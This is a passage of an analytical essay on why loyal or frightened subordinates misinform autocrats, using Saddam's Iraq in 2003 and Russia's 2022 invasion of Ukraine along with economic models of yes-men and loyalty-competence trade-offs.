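# How loyal subordinates misinform leaders: Iraq in 2003, Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the heads of AI developers

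## The two wars, and how a leader comes to be misinformed

A head of state sees very little of his army, his enemies or his own country first-hand. He learns about them from subordinates, who depend on him for their posts and sometimes for their lives. If he appoints people for their loyalty and punishes those who bring bad news, he may base his decisions on reports written to please him. Two recent wars are the usual examples. Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979, misjudged the American-led invasion that removed him in 2003, and Vladimir Putin, president of Russia, misjudged Ukraine, which he invaded in 2022. Commentators have often blamed both mistakes on frightened or flattering subordinates. Whether they are right depends on what the subordinates knew and what they told their leaders.

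### The two wars

A US-led coalition invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US military study of the war from the Iraqi side, Saddam thought the Americans were too afraid of casualties to fight their way to Baghdad, and he counted on France and Russia to prevent the war. At most he expected bombing, as in December 1998, and a few small ground attacks near the borders. He worried more about a coup or an uprising at home. The coalition sent in its ground forces at the same time as its aircraft, which surprised the whole Iraqi leadership. American tanks were in central Baghdad within three weeks, and the regime collapsed on 9 April. American soldiers caught Saddam that December, and the new Iraqi government hanged him on 30 December 2006.

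Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Putin had argued in an essay the previous July that Ukrainians thought well of Russians and belonged to the same civilisation, and that the government in Kyiv was keeping the two peoples apart. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the invasion plan. It was published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The planners allowed ten days for the invasion and meant to have Ukraine ready for annexation by August. They assumed that most Ukrainians were apathetic, that officials would flee or fall into Russian hands, and that the Russian army would win any battle it had to fight. Deception gave the Russians a twelve-to-one advantage in forces north of Kyiv, but they failed to take the city. By early April they had turned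 to the Donbas, in the east, and the war went on for years.

### The rulers and their institutions

Both men are examples of a personalist ruler, who personally controls appointments, the security forces and the major decisions, and whom no institution can overrule. By the early 1990s Saddam was president, prime minister, chairman of the Revolutionary Command Council, head of the ruling party and commander of the armed forces. Putin holds fewer formal offices, but a very small group drew up the invasion plan on his instructions, and no institution could have stopped it.

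Saddam had organised the secret police of his Baath Party, an Arab nationalist movement that took power in a coup in 1968. Party officials in the provincial cities sent Baghdad their own reports in addition to the army's. Saddam distrusted the regular army, and during the war with Iran in the 1980s he built up the Republican Guard, a separate force with the best equipment and closer ties to the regime. In March 1991 the Guard put down the uprisings that followed his defeat in Kuwait, but later in the decade some of its members attempted a coup. Saddam then relied on another force, the Special Republican Guard, whose men his security services screened for loyalty. It was the only military force he allowed into Baghdad until the first week of April 2003.

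In Russia, the most important institution for this subject is the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the Soviet KGB. It is chiefly a domestic agency, but its Fifth Service works abroad. According to RUSI's *The Kaleidoscopic Campaigning of Russia’s Special Services*, the FSB kept the KGB's files and informants in the other former Soviet republics when the Soviet Union broke up, and so the Fifth Service, under Colonel General Sergei Beseda, became an espionage organisation for those countries, including Ukraine. The SVR and military intelligence also spy abroad. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the SVR as the direct successor to the KGB's foreign branch. Military intelligence belongs to the General Staff, which plans the armed forces' operations under General Valery Gerasimov. Putin chairs the Security Council, where the heads of the security agencies meet senior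 ministers. The council advises him and cannot outvote him.

Iraq's several armies were a form of coup-proofing, which means arranging armed forces and security services so that they cannot overthrow the ruler, even though this often makes them worse at fighting. Saddam stationed the regular army in an outer ring, the Republican Guard nearer the centre and the Special Republican Guard in the capital. The army could not even have maps of Baghdad. His fear of revolt had some basis. Brigadier General Anthony Cucolo, whose centre produced the Iraqi study, told reporters that Saddam believed he had lost control of every province but one in the 1991 uprising (DVIDS, *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, 2006). A ruler who remembers this faces a loyalty-competence trade-off, the choice between an able subordinate who may be dangerous and a safe one who knows or does less. Saddam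 mostly chose the safe one. The evidence of coup-proofing in Russia is thinner. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe armed forces subordinate to the special services, which fits the pattern but does not prove that Putin feared a coup.

Both rulers also practised compartmentalisation, which means restricting information so that each official sees only a part and nobody can check the whole. Saddam used it to prevent plots, and his security services kept neighbouring units from coordinating their defence plans. According to Cucolo, neither Saddam nor anyone under him clearly understood what the Iraqi forces could do. Putin used it to keep the invasion a surprise. Even deputy heads of branches in the General Staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand, and the fighting units learned only hours before. The secrecy helped to deceive the Ukrainians, but it also left hardly anyone who could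 question the planners' assumptions. Every government keeps its war plans secret, so compartmentalisation alone is not a sign of a personalist ruler.

### Four ways to a false picture

Suppose a president wants to know whether an armoured brigade can cross the border next month, and half of its tanks have no working engine. There are at least four ways he could come to believe the brigade is ready.

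A subordinate may misinform the leader out of ignorance. The brigade's commander is the president's cousin, who got the post because he would never join a coup. He has not inspected a tank since, and he sincerely reports that all is well. An able officer can be just as ignorant if compartmentalisation bars another department from showing him the repair records.

Another is fear. This commander has counted the engines. His predecessor reported a shortage and went to prison, so he writes "ready".

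Ambition can lead a subordinate to misinform a leader even when he faces no threat. Here too the commander has counted the engines, and nobody would punish him for reporting what he found. But a higher command is about to open up, and everyone knows the president is proud of the brigade. The commander writes "ready" and hopes for the promotion. He is responding to a yes-man incentive, the reward for agreeing with a superior who judges reports by how well they match what he already believes.

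In the last variant, the commander accurately reports that half the tanks cannot move, but the president replies that generals always want more spare parts and orders the march. The fault here is motivated reasoning, a leader's tendency to accept evidence that suits him and discount the rest.

The frightened commander and the ambitious one both shade their reports, meaning that they change, omit or soften what they know so that the president will like it better. The cousin and the honest commander do not. The four stories call for different remedies, even though they look much the same to an outsider, who sees only that the tanks break down and the president is surprised. A promise not to punish bad news would help the frightened commander speak but would do nothing about the cousin. An independent channel, meaning a source of reports whose career and safety do not depend on the people it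 reports about, could catch the missing engines in the first three stories, provided the inspector does not fear the president himself. It would not help in the last, where the president has already heard the truth.

In real governments these causes occur together, and the Joint Center for Operational Analysis found all of them in Iraq. Fear rightly gets most of the attention, but the head of Iraq's military industries also described poorly paid professors who exaggerated their results because Saddam rewarded promising weapons projects with money and cars. The Joint Center doubted that accurate reports would have saved Saddam, given how he made decisions.

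One cause can also produce another, as when fear in the lower ranks leads to honest error higher up. An Iraqi air defence general recalled that "one lied to the other from the first lieutenant up" until the report reached Saddam. In such a chain, a lieutenant may falsify a figure out of fear, and a general several ranks above him, who cannot check it, may honestly pass it on to the leader.

### Four tests

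"His subordinates misled him" is really four claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. Every case, whether Iraqi, Russian, Western or corporate, has to meet the same tests:

1. The subordinate knew better.
2. He shaded the report.
3. The leader believed it.
4. A true report would have changed the decision.

The president's cousin was a bad appointment, but he didn't know better, so he did not mislead anyone on purpose. If the commander reports honestly and the president dismisses the report, nobody has slanted the information.

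It is hard to tell whether a leader believes what his staff tell him. He may know that they flatter him and allow for it, or he may repeat a claim in public because it is good propaganda. In 1995 Saddam raged at a general who told a conference that Iraq could not match American forces. The Iraqi study suggests that his anger was more theatrical than real, though the story is often used to illustrate his refusal to listen. Saddam could not admit in front of his officers that he had lost the 1991 war, yet he had ordered studies of how other countries had fought the Americans.

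No document can settle whether a true report would have changed the decision, because the question is about something that did not happen. Whether it would have changed the result of the war is a separate question. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis judged that even the best defensive plan available to Baghdad would probably have caused more coalition casualties without changing the outcome. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, attributes Russia's failures to poor planning, bad logistics and low combat readiness, among other things, and an army can have all of these problems under a well-informed president.

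The two leaders also had different decisions to make, since Putin could have called off his war but Saddam could not stop the American invasion by himself. Better information might have led Saddam to place his troops differently or to concede more before the invasion, and the argument that his subordinates misled him has to be about choices like these.

### What the evidence is worth

For Iraq the evidence is unusually good. When the regime fell, the Americans captured its papers and many of its leading men, and US Joint Forces Command assigned a small team under Kevin Woods to study this evidence for two years. The team had access to almost 600,000 files, including thousands of audio and video recordings. It screened most of the files by keyword, drew on almost 700 and cited more than 100. It also identified 20 of the 55 most wanted Iraqis as the most likely to know how the regime had run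 the war. Saddam was captured too late to be among the men it interviewed, but the team saw most of the records of his questioning by others.

Each kind of source suits a different test. A captured file is good evidence that someone shaded a report, if one can compare it with the facts, but it is poor evidence of the facts themselves, because Iraqi units always rated their morale, training and equipment "good" or "very good". The tapes are the best evidence of what Saddam believed, although he was talking to an audience. Historians trying to establish what the subordinates knew depend heavily on the subordinates' own later accounts.

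The interviews are the study's weak point, because the prisoners were talking to the army that had beaten them, and some hoped for favours or had crimes to hide. Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, known as "Chemical Ali" after the gas attacks on the Kurds, had an excellent memory except about his own actions. Most of the others had at least some reason to blame Saddam. A defeated general also looks better if he knew the truth and was afraid to speak than if he knew nothing, so the interviews probably overstate fear and understate ignorance. Several of the study's most striking stories about lying come from one man, Lieutenant General Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard corps commander who appears in them as the officer who spoke up. The team interviewed him five times, for more than 20 hours, and found him truthful.

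Outsiders can check only part of this. In an interview with Young (2024), *Humanizing, Not Sanitizing, Saddam*, the American journalist Steve Coll said that scholars had used some of the tapes and files after their release began around 2007, but that the collection then became unavailable again. Coll obtained a batch of it through a lawsuit. But nothing like it exists for Russia, where the regime is still in place and its archives are closed.

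The available evidence consists mostly of leaks, intercepts, captured military papers and statements by officials of states hostile to Russia. Zabrodskyi and colleagues worked from Ukrainian General Staff data, much of it secret, and two of the four had taken part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. They gave no citations and asked readers to treat the result as testimony, not scholarship. Three of the four went on to write RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons from Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*, published in March 2023. Its sources included captured documents, intercepted communications and Ukrainian intelligence officials, according to Starr FM's *Russian spies more effective than army say experts* (2023). The three analysts concluded that Russian services appear to have "a systemic problem of overreporting one’s successes and concealing weaknesses to superiors",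 as quoted in the Washington Post's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023). But a government at war has an interest in portraying its enemy's spies as liars, and readers cannot inspect the material.

The captured orders are the firmest part of the Russian evidence. Near Kyiv in March 2022, the Ukrainians captured a timetable of the 1st Guards Tank Army, under which the force would be dealing with scattered remnants of resistance by the tenth day. The timetable is solid proof of what the planners assumed, but not of who had given Putin that idea or whether that person believed it. The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, describes the Fifth Service as Putin's main source of intelligence analysis and says he readily accepted its inaccurate reports. That may well be right, but there are no public tapes from Putin's office, as there are from Saddam's, to check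 it against. However, the RUSI analysts write that the head of the SVR told Putin his service needed more time and asked him to delay the invasion, and that Putin refused. If the story is true, at least one subordinate did bring him unwelcome advice.

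## Why subordinates shade their reports: two formal models

We can't tell from a few remembered conversations why one spy chief asks for a delay and another keeps quiet. Economists approach the question by imagining a subordinate who cares mostly about his own prospects. They work out which report would serve him best, and then ask what a sensible superior would do about it. Of the two models most relevant here, one concerns an employee who tells the boss what the boss already thinks, and the other concerns an adviser who may want his ruler to fall.

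### Agreeing with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) models a firm that wants an employee to find something out but cannot see how hard he works. If the firm could later check his answer against the facts, it would pay him for being right. Often it can't, so the boss judges the answer by whether it matches what the boss already believes. Because the boss knows something about the question, an employee who has done his homework will agree with him more often than one who has guessed, so paying for agreement rewards work. But it also gives the employee a reason to conform to the boss's opinion.

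In an example with invented figures, a president wants to know whether a foreign city will resist his army, and at the outset either answer is equally likely. His own hunch is right 70% of the time. An analyst who does the research is right 80% of the time, and his mistakes have nothing to do with the president's. An analyst who does no research can only guess, and is right 50% of the time. The president pays a bonus whenever the analyst's answer matches his hunch. This rewards research, but only weakly, because an honest analyst who has done the research gets the bonus 62% of the time (56% when both are right and 6% when both are wrong), while one who guesses gets it 50% of the time.

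Now suppose an aide lets slip what the president thinks, and the aide is right about the president's view nine times in ten. When the tip contradicts the analyst's research, he has about a 15% chance of the bonus if he reports his finding and an 85% chance if he repeats the tip, so he repeats the tip. Next time he will skip the research, since it no longer affects what he writes. His reports are now right 66% of the time, less often than the president's unaided hunch. But the president sees an expert agree with him nine times in ten. If he mistakes this for independent confirmation, he will feel about 90% sure of something he should still be only 70% sure of.

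A larger bonus gives the analyst more reason to conform. Suppose writing something he disbelieves feels as bad to him as losing $100, and doing the research feels as bad as losing $20. With a bonus of $100, conforming would gain him only about $70, so he stays honest. But the research raises his chance of the bonus by only 12 points, which is worth $12, so he doesn't do it. If the president doubles the bonus, the research becomes worth $24 and the analyst does it. But when the tip arrives, conforming would gain him about $140, which is more than $100, so he suppresses what he found. In this example, no bonus gets the president both the research and an honest report of it.

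Prendergast's general result is similar. Workers wish to conform because of the firm's need to make them work, and a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep them honest. The losses arise even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they don't mind uncertainty in their pay. Prendergast also expected firms with this problem to centralise their decisions, presumably because a boss who keeps hearing his own opinion has little to gain from delegating.

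This analyst, like the brigade commander who hoped for promotion, has nothing to fear, and the boss need not be vain. A ruler who punishes disagreement worsens the problem in the same way as the larger bonus does, because avoiding prison is worth far more to a subordinate than $200.

Other economists have disputed how unavoidable the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argued that a firm can design a contract under which the worker makes the effort and tells the truth. That may work for a firm that can commit itself to such a contract, but nobody can hold a personalist ruler to what he promises his generals. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face little or no such correction. Block was writing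 in a journal of the free-market Austrian school, and bankruptcy comes too late to help the firm that suffers it. Still, he has a point about feedback, because a ruler can go years without a serious test of his army.

### The adviser who may want the ruler to fall

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled the trade-off between loyalty and competence in a 2011 article, *Dictators and Their Viziers*. They later built it into a theory of how dictatorships decay, which they set out in full in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023).

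In each period their ruler is either vulnerable, with probability q, or safe, and he doesn't know which. He can take strong measures, which are costly but always save him. Or he can do nothing, which is free but loses him power if he is vulnerable. To help him choose, he appoints a lieutenant whose competence, θ, lies between 0 and 1. Any lieutenant notices a real danger. When the ruler is safe, the lieutenant recognises this with probability θ, and otherwise he sees a danger that isn't there. So incompetence in this model means false alarms. (One sentence of the paper describes the signals the other way round, but the formula and the derivation work like this.)

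The lieutenant also keeps secret the reward, R, that he could expect from the challenger if the ruler fell. When he sees signs of danger, he can report them, in which case the ruler survives and pays him a wage, w. Or he can betray the ruler by telling the ruler he is safe. If the danger is real, the ruler falls and the lieutenant collects R. If it was a false alarm, the ruler survives, learns of the lie and imposes a penalty, π, on the lieutenant.

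His choice depends on how far he can trust his own alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger is real is

p = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − θ)).

Betrayal brings him R with probability p and −π with probability 1 − p, while honesty brings him w for certain. He therefore betrays the ruler if pR − (1 − p)π is greater than w, which means

R > (w + (1 − p)π) / p.

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable in a fifth of all periods (q = 0.2), the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4:

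| Competence (θ) | Chance that an alarm is real (p) | Reward above which he betrays | Periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11 | 40% |
| 0 | 20% | 21 | 80% |

The perfectly able lieutenant knows when the danger is real, so he runs no risk by lying, and anyone who offers him more than his wage can bribe him. The useless one sees danger in every period. He would need more than 21 times his wage to lie, because four times out of five the ruler would survive and punish him. He stays loyal because he can't rely on his own judgement, but his false alarms lead the ruler to take strong measures that aren't needed.

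How much loyalty the ruler wants depends on what happens to him if he falls. Suppose that rewards for betrayal average 10, with small ones more common than large ones (an exponential distribution), and that strong measures cost 1. The ruler then has an 18% chance of losing power in each period with the able lieutenant, 7% with the middling one and 2% with the useless one. But he bears the cost of strong measures in 2%, 40% and 88% of periods respectively. The next table adds this cost to the expected loss from an overthrow. The "stakes" are how much worse off the ruler is if he loses power than if he keeps it.

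| Competence (θ) | Total cost, stakes of 2 | Total cost, stakes of 5 | Total cost, stakes of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 3.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

Egorov and Sonin proved that a ruler chooses a less competent lieutenant when the stakes are higher, when he is vulnerable more often, and when strong measures are less burdensome for him. For example, he picks an able lieutenant if he could retire quietly after losing power, but an incompetent one if he expects to be hanged.

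### How repression raises the stakes

In the 2023 theory, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to repress the loser. Repression may give him a period without any challenger, but it also gives him a reputation for repression that he cannot undo, so he has no reason to hold back the next time. Anyone who overthrows him knows this and has good reason to repress him in turn. Because losing power would now be worse for him, he appoints people who are more loyal and less able.

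Autocracies can avoid this outcome. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the 19th century held the office more than once. A leader who can lose power and return has less to fear from an able minister. But their model always has an equilibrium in which every winner represses the loser, because a ruler who expects to be repressed if he loses, whatever he does now, gains nothing by restraint.

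I would not lean on the theory too heavily as an explanation of Putin's decision.

In the model, a less able lieutenant raises too many alarms, and the ruler's chance of surviving goes up. Such a regime's typical mistake is an expensive measure against an imaginary danger. The invasion of Ukraine could fit this pattern if Putin's advisers exaggerated a threat to him, but the usual account is that they promised him an easy victory. In the model, false reassurance comes from able traitors. Egorov and Sonin illustrate the theory with disasters such as the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 and Mao's Great Leap Forward, but these examples can't show how often autocrats decide well. In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, Sonin called the 2011 version a "toy model", good for a rough idea but often impractical for precise forecasts.

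### Do rulers really choose the less able?

Egorov and Sonin cite Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), Bai and Zhou (2019), Shih (2022) and Mattingly (2022) as empirical confirmation of the trade-off between loyalty and ability. All four works are about China, whose ruling party has institutions that Saddam's Iraq lacked, so they offer limited support for a general law. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim also find that connections and performance are complementary in Chinese political selection, which seems to describe a ruler who rewards ability in people he already trusts more than one who chooses between loyalty and ability.

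Jones and Olken (2005) used the unexpected deaths of leaders to measure how much individual leaders matter for economic growth. According to Egorov and Sonin, Jones and Olken found the worst effects under unconstrained autocrats. This fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if those rulers received excellent advice and ignored it. Egorov and Sonin also acknowledge exceptions, such as Franco, who brought in competent reformers in the late 1950s, some two decades into his rule in Spain.

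Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, finds a similar trade-off without any secret betrayal. In his model, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and the ruler's survival depends on that choice. The subordinate's choice depends on where else he could go. An able minister may be useful to the next ruler too, but a mediocre one may have no future without his patron.

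Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja change the model further in a paper listed for the session *Models of Autocracy* (2026) of the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics. In their version, the ruler may choose to have no deputy, and the threat comes from the deputy, who may seize power and then face the same problem. They find that rulers who appoint a deputy avoid both the very able and the very incompetent. Gehlbach calls this the Molotov Principle, after Stalin's right-hand man, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. An incompetent ruler may do without a deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, because he would have to share too much of the spoils to prevent a coup. A very competent ruler can have a very competent deputy, and Gehlbach's example is Atatürk, who relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his time in power. If this is right, loyal subordinates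 may also be able, and historians have to judge the ability of a ruler's men case by case.

### Telling the conformist from the loyal fool

In Prendergast's model, a subordinate knowingly shades his report to match his superior's view. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the loyal but incompetent subordinate believes what he reports, like the president's cousin with the broken tanks. The subordinate who lies is competent and hopes to serve a new leader.

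A historian with good enough records could tell the conformist, the loyal fool and the able lieutenant apart. A conformist's private notes will be more accurate than his reports, and his reports will change when the leader changes his mind. His reports will also be more accurate on questions where he doesn't know what the leader thinks. A loyal fool will make the same mistakes in his diary as in his reports, including on subjects that don't interest the leader. If the able lieutenant has lied, the historian should find that he had something to gain from the leader's enemies.

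The remedies differ too. A leader with conformists around him can keep his opinion to himself until he has heard theirs, pay them a flat salary, or wait and judge their reports against what happens. None of these would make an incompetent subordinate more capable. The ruler would have to appoint abler people instead, and he will dare to do that only if losing office no longer means prison or death.

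Punishment also works differently in the two models. Egorov and Sonin's ruler eventually learns what his lieutenant saw, so he punishes actual lies, and harsher punishment makes all but the perfectly informed lieutenant more loyal. Prendergast's boss never learns the truth and can only punish disagreement, which produces more lies. A ruler who believes he is in the first situation when he is in the second will get worse reports each time he makes punishment harsher. Adding a second adviser won't necessarily solve the problem. Egorov and Sonin say that their main results also hold for a council, although its members would have to coordinate their betrayal.

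### Six small exaggerations

Both models have a single subordinate who reports directly to the leader, but an army has many ranks, and small changes compound on the way up. Suppose a unit has 100 working vehicles and the figure passes through six levels of command, each of which adds 15%. It becomes 115, then 132, 152, 175, 201 and finally 231, so the leader believes the unit has more than twice as many working vehicles as it does. Bad news shrinks in the same way. If each level takes 15% off a report of 100 casualties, the leader hears of about 38.

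A leader who knows about this could divide by 2.31 to recover the true figure, but only if he knows how much each level adds. If each level might add anything from 5% to 25%, the true number behind a report of 231 vehicles could be anywhere from 61 to 172. Such a leader will also discount an honest unit's accurate figures along with everyone else's inflated ones.

### Is an ignorant dictator less secure?

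In 1998 the political economist Ronald Wintrobe described a similar predicament, which he called the dictator's dilemma. The more a dictator frightens people, the less they tell him what they think, and so, Wintrobe argued, the more reason he has to feel insecure. Gehlbach and Luo (2022) questioned the last step in an early version of *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* They claimed that the dilemma disappears if the dictator can adjust punishment finely enough to produce any level of self-censorship he wants. In a later version, Gehlbach, Luo and two co-authors (2024) found that whether the dilemma exists depends on how repressive the regime is.

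In their model repression hides discontent, as Wintrobe said, but it also makes sending out the security forces easier. The opposition is as uncertain about public opinion as the ruler is. For example, a ruler might have a 30% chance of being popular. If he is popular, the crowd always cheers. If he isn't, it still cheers 10% of the time in a mild regime, 50% in a harsher one and 90% in a very harsh one. After hearing cheers, both sides put the chance that he is popular at 81%, 46% and 32% respectively. If the opposition finds a challenge worthwhile only when the chance that he is unpopular exceeds 30%, it won't challenge him in the mild regime, where that chance is 19%, and he has no dilemma.

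In the other two it will challenge him unless he sends out his forces. Suppose sending them out reduces the value of staying in power by 70% in the harsher regime, but by only 20% in the very harsh one, where the forces are already on the payroll. The ruler of the harsher regime then does better to gamble on the cheers, which gives him a 46% chance of survival. The ruler of the very harsh one sends out the forces and survives. He knows the least about public opinion of the three, but he is safer than the ruler who gambles. Gehlbach and colleagues think Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania lost such a gamble. In late 1989 he addressed a crowd that his party had assembled in Bucharest, where people jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

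A managed election can improve the ruler's odds of survival. He arranges to win whenever he is popular. When he isn't, he steals the election as often as he can while the opposition still treats a victory as evidence of his popularity. In the harsher regime of the example, this raises his chance of survival from 46% to 66%. The journal version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), concludes that manipulating information this way can allow more repression.

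These results limit what one can infer from fear alone, since a ruler may know little about his people and still be secure. But the results concern enemies at home. A ruler can use police against them even when he knows little about them, but police cannot help him judge how a foreign army will fight.

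## Iraq before the invasion: loyal commanders and Saddam's expectation of a limited war

Saddam used his army mainly to protect himself from Iraqis. A senior Republican Guard officer recalled that after the uprisings of 1991 Saddam gave it three tasks: to secure the regime, to prepare for threats from neighbouring countries, and only then to defend Iraq against another American-led attack. When Kevin Woods, who led the US military's study of the Iraqi side, asked captured generals to rank the dangers to their country, he had expected roughly the opposite order. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, the transcript of a public discussion, Woods recalled the defence minister explaining the ranking by saying that a man with a knife at his belly worries about the knife, even if you tell him there is a rifleman over the hill.

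### Commanders chosen by blood and tribe

Major General Barzan Abd al-Ghafur, a cousin of Saddam's whom other generals openly derided, commanded the Special Republican Guard, which was to make the regime's last stand in Baghdad. American planners had assumed that its commander would be excellent. The defence minister told interviewers for the Joint Center for Operational Analysis that, besides being a relative, Barzan was qualified because he was not intelligent enough to threaten the regime or brave enough to join anyone else's plot. Barzan hadn't wanted the post, which he called the most dangerous job in the regime, and he spent most of the war in hiding.

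In Egorov and Sonin's model, an incompetent lieutenant stays loyal because he can't tell when a betrayal would succeed. Barzan seems to have been loyal simply because he was timid and no plotter would have relied on him. Either way, Saddam gained some safety from a coup but gave up a competent defence of his capital.

Saddam also put loyalty first when he filled other posts. In 2001 he put his younger son, Qusay, at the head of the Republican Guard, although Qusay's only experience of war was a short stay at the Iranian front in 1984. He also divided the country into four regions and gave them to Qusay, his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid and two old political allies. None of the four had any real experience of manoeuvring ground forces in battle. In March 2003 one of them, who was responsible for several cities south of Baghdad, got a new military adviser for the land campaign, a man who had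 spent almost forty years in the navy.

But choosing relatives did not always mean choosing fools. The Al-Nida armoured division, which guarded the eastern approaches to Baghdad, was the best equipped in the army. Its commander came from Saddam's home town of Tikrit and was the son of one of his cousins. He planned his own training, moved one of his brigades to a new base and held exercises in urban fighting. The commander of the Baghdad Division, who had no such connection, could not move a brigade without permission, and staff officers who had never visited his sector told him where to put his smallest units. When interviewers asked the Al-Nida commander why he had so much more freedom, he answered that he was a Tikriti and the others were not. (His division still dug as many as four shelters for every fighting position, which suggests what he thought of its chances.)

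His family tie let him do his job. Elsewhere, much of the damage came from the restrictions Saddam placed on officers he did not trust. He stopped the army from training hard because he feared an exercise might turn into a coup. At least five security organisations watched each senior commander, and they sent new spies to report on the spies already there. Officers stopped meeting socially in case someone mistook a dinner for a conspiracy. Lieutenant General Raad Hamdani, who commanded the Guard's II Corps, invited all the spies to his staff meetings, including those he wasn't supposed to know about, because a spy who missed a meeting might report it as secret.

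The commander of the Guard's I Corps could not ask neighbouring units where they were, so he sent out his own scouts to find them. Even an honest officer in that position had no accurate picture to pass on to his superiors.

### What officers had learned to fear

Saddam took full power in July 1979 and purged his party at once. At a meeting of its leaders, he sat smoking cigars while his aides announced they had discovered a plot and named 66 senior members as traitors. Guards led the men out of the hall. The Joint Center says all 66 were executed, which is more than most histories report. It also repeats a claim that their replacements supplied the firing squads. Tariq Aziz, who served Saddam for decades as foreign minister and deputy prime minister, called the purge the cruellest thing he knew Saddam had done.

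Three years later, at a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. In the best-known account, the health minister suggested that Saddam step down until there was peace, and the next day the minister's wife received her husband's body in pieces. This account comes from the minister's relative, who later headed Iraq's military industries. The regime said the minister was killed for importing a medicine that killed patients. That charge may have been a pretext, or the relative may have embellished the story. The relative said the other ministers were unanimous that Saddam must stay, and the story could have discouraged them from dissenting whether or not it was true.

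Saddam treated later dissenters more mildly, but also less predictably. In September 1990 the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, told him that a war over Kuwait was coming and Iraq would lose. Saddam ended the meeting before al-Khazraji had finished and later dismissed him. In 1994, when Saddam wanted to invade Kuwait a second time, several division commanders warned him that the Guard was not ready to fight the Americans. He reportedly considered imprisoning the most outspoken of them but only told him not to read so much. But a brigadier spent more than a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. Hamdani, whom Saddam had publicly accused of thinking like an American, went on to command a corps.

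A general could not tell from these cases what would happen to him if he was honest. He might well go unpunished, but the worst outcome was bad enough to make silence safer. In December 2002 some Guard commanders resolved to tell Saddam the truth about the army's condition. Shortly before the meeting, Saddam's personal secretary told them they had to make the president happy, and they lied to him again.

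Even brave and capable officers kept silent. The defence minister, Sultan Hashim, had fought in every war since 1968, and his peers considered him one of the best soldiers in Iraq. Yet at a planning conference before the invasion, he said nothing while officers junior to him raised objections. Hamdani thought Hashim had given up his own judgement to keep Saddam's favour, which sounds more like ambition than fear.

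Other advisers tried to guess Saddam's opinion. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion, heard that this happened in the Quartet, a committee of four senior men who advised Saddam on foreign policy. The Quartet considered only the questions he sent it. Such committees generally assumed he already had a preferred answer and spent their time trying to work out what it was. Aziz, who sat on the Quartet, said its chairman then told Saddam whatever he guessed Saddam wanted to hear.

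This is close to Prendergast's model, but subordinates could also guess wrong. In 2002 and 2003 factory managers obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because they thought Saddam wanted them to, although he had already decided to cooperate. His vice-president had to talk to weapons industry staff for three hours to convince them that the policy had changed.

### Vehicles that would not start

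Some of the false reports were about things anyone could have checked. At the end of 2000, Saddam learned that about 70 military vehicles were out of action and told Qusay to deal with it. Republican Guard mechanics said they could repair them if they had the money, and Qusay provided it. When his representative came to look, he found the vehicles in two rows of 35, clean and freshly painted. At a second inspection, drivers were supposed to move every vehicle to the other side of the park, but none of them would start. Qusay gave instructions not to tell Saddam, because he had already reported to him that the vehicles were working.

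The story comes from one former official, whose interrogation report remained secret. If it is accurate, the mechanics deceived Qusay, who then deceived his father. The inspection exposed the fraud, but the inspectors answered to Qusay, who did not pass the result on.

Hamdani, the general at whom Saddam had raged at the conference of December 1995, said that air force officers changed a report after seeing how Saddam reacted to another one. Their study, due about two days after the conference, had concluded that the air force would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of spare parts and training. They rewrote it to say that the air force would be stronger by then.

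The Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's weapons development, seems to have been the biggest source of false reports. Its annual report for 2002–2003 listed more than 170 research projects, worth over 320 million dinars. According to one senior official, its leaders were so afraid of Saddam that when he ordered a weapon they knew Iraq could not build, they told him it would be easy. When he asked about progress, they faked plans and designs. The former head of the navy asked the commission for boats and missiles. It produced the missile launchers but not the missiles, and the boats had not arrived when the war began. Woods told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the sailors eventually started building their own. In late 2002 Saddam ordered the commission to give a young hacker anything he needed to infect American satellites with a computer virus.

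Senior officials blamed each other for this. Aziz called the commission's staff liars who made up secret weapons to get money and cars out of Saddam. The commission's head, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, blamed outsiders who took their pet projects straight to the president, with some reason. Saddam liked to hear from people who went around their superiors because it kept the superiors in check, and the Iraq Survey Group found that weapons scientists used this to persuade him to back doubtful ideas. In January 2000 a retired scientist won his support for a drone over Huwaysh's objections, but the project never got past two prototypes. People who bypass the hierarchy may also want something, so their reports aren't necessarily more accurate.

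### Weapons that nobody could rule out

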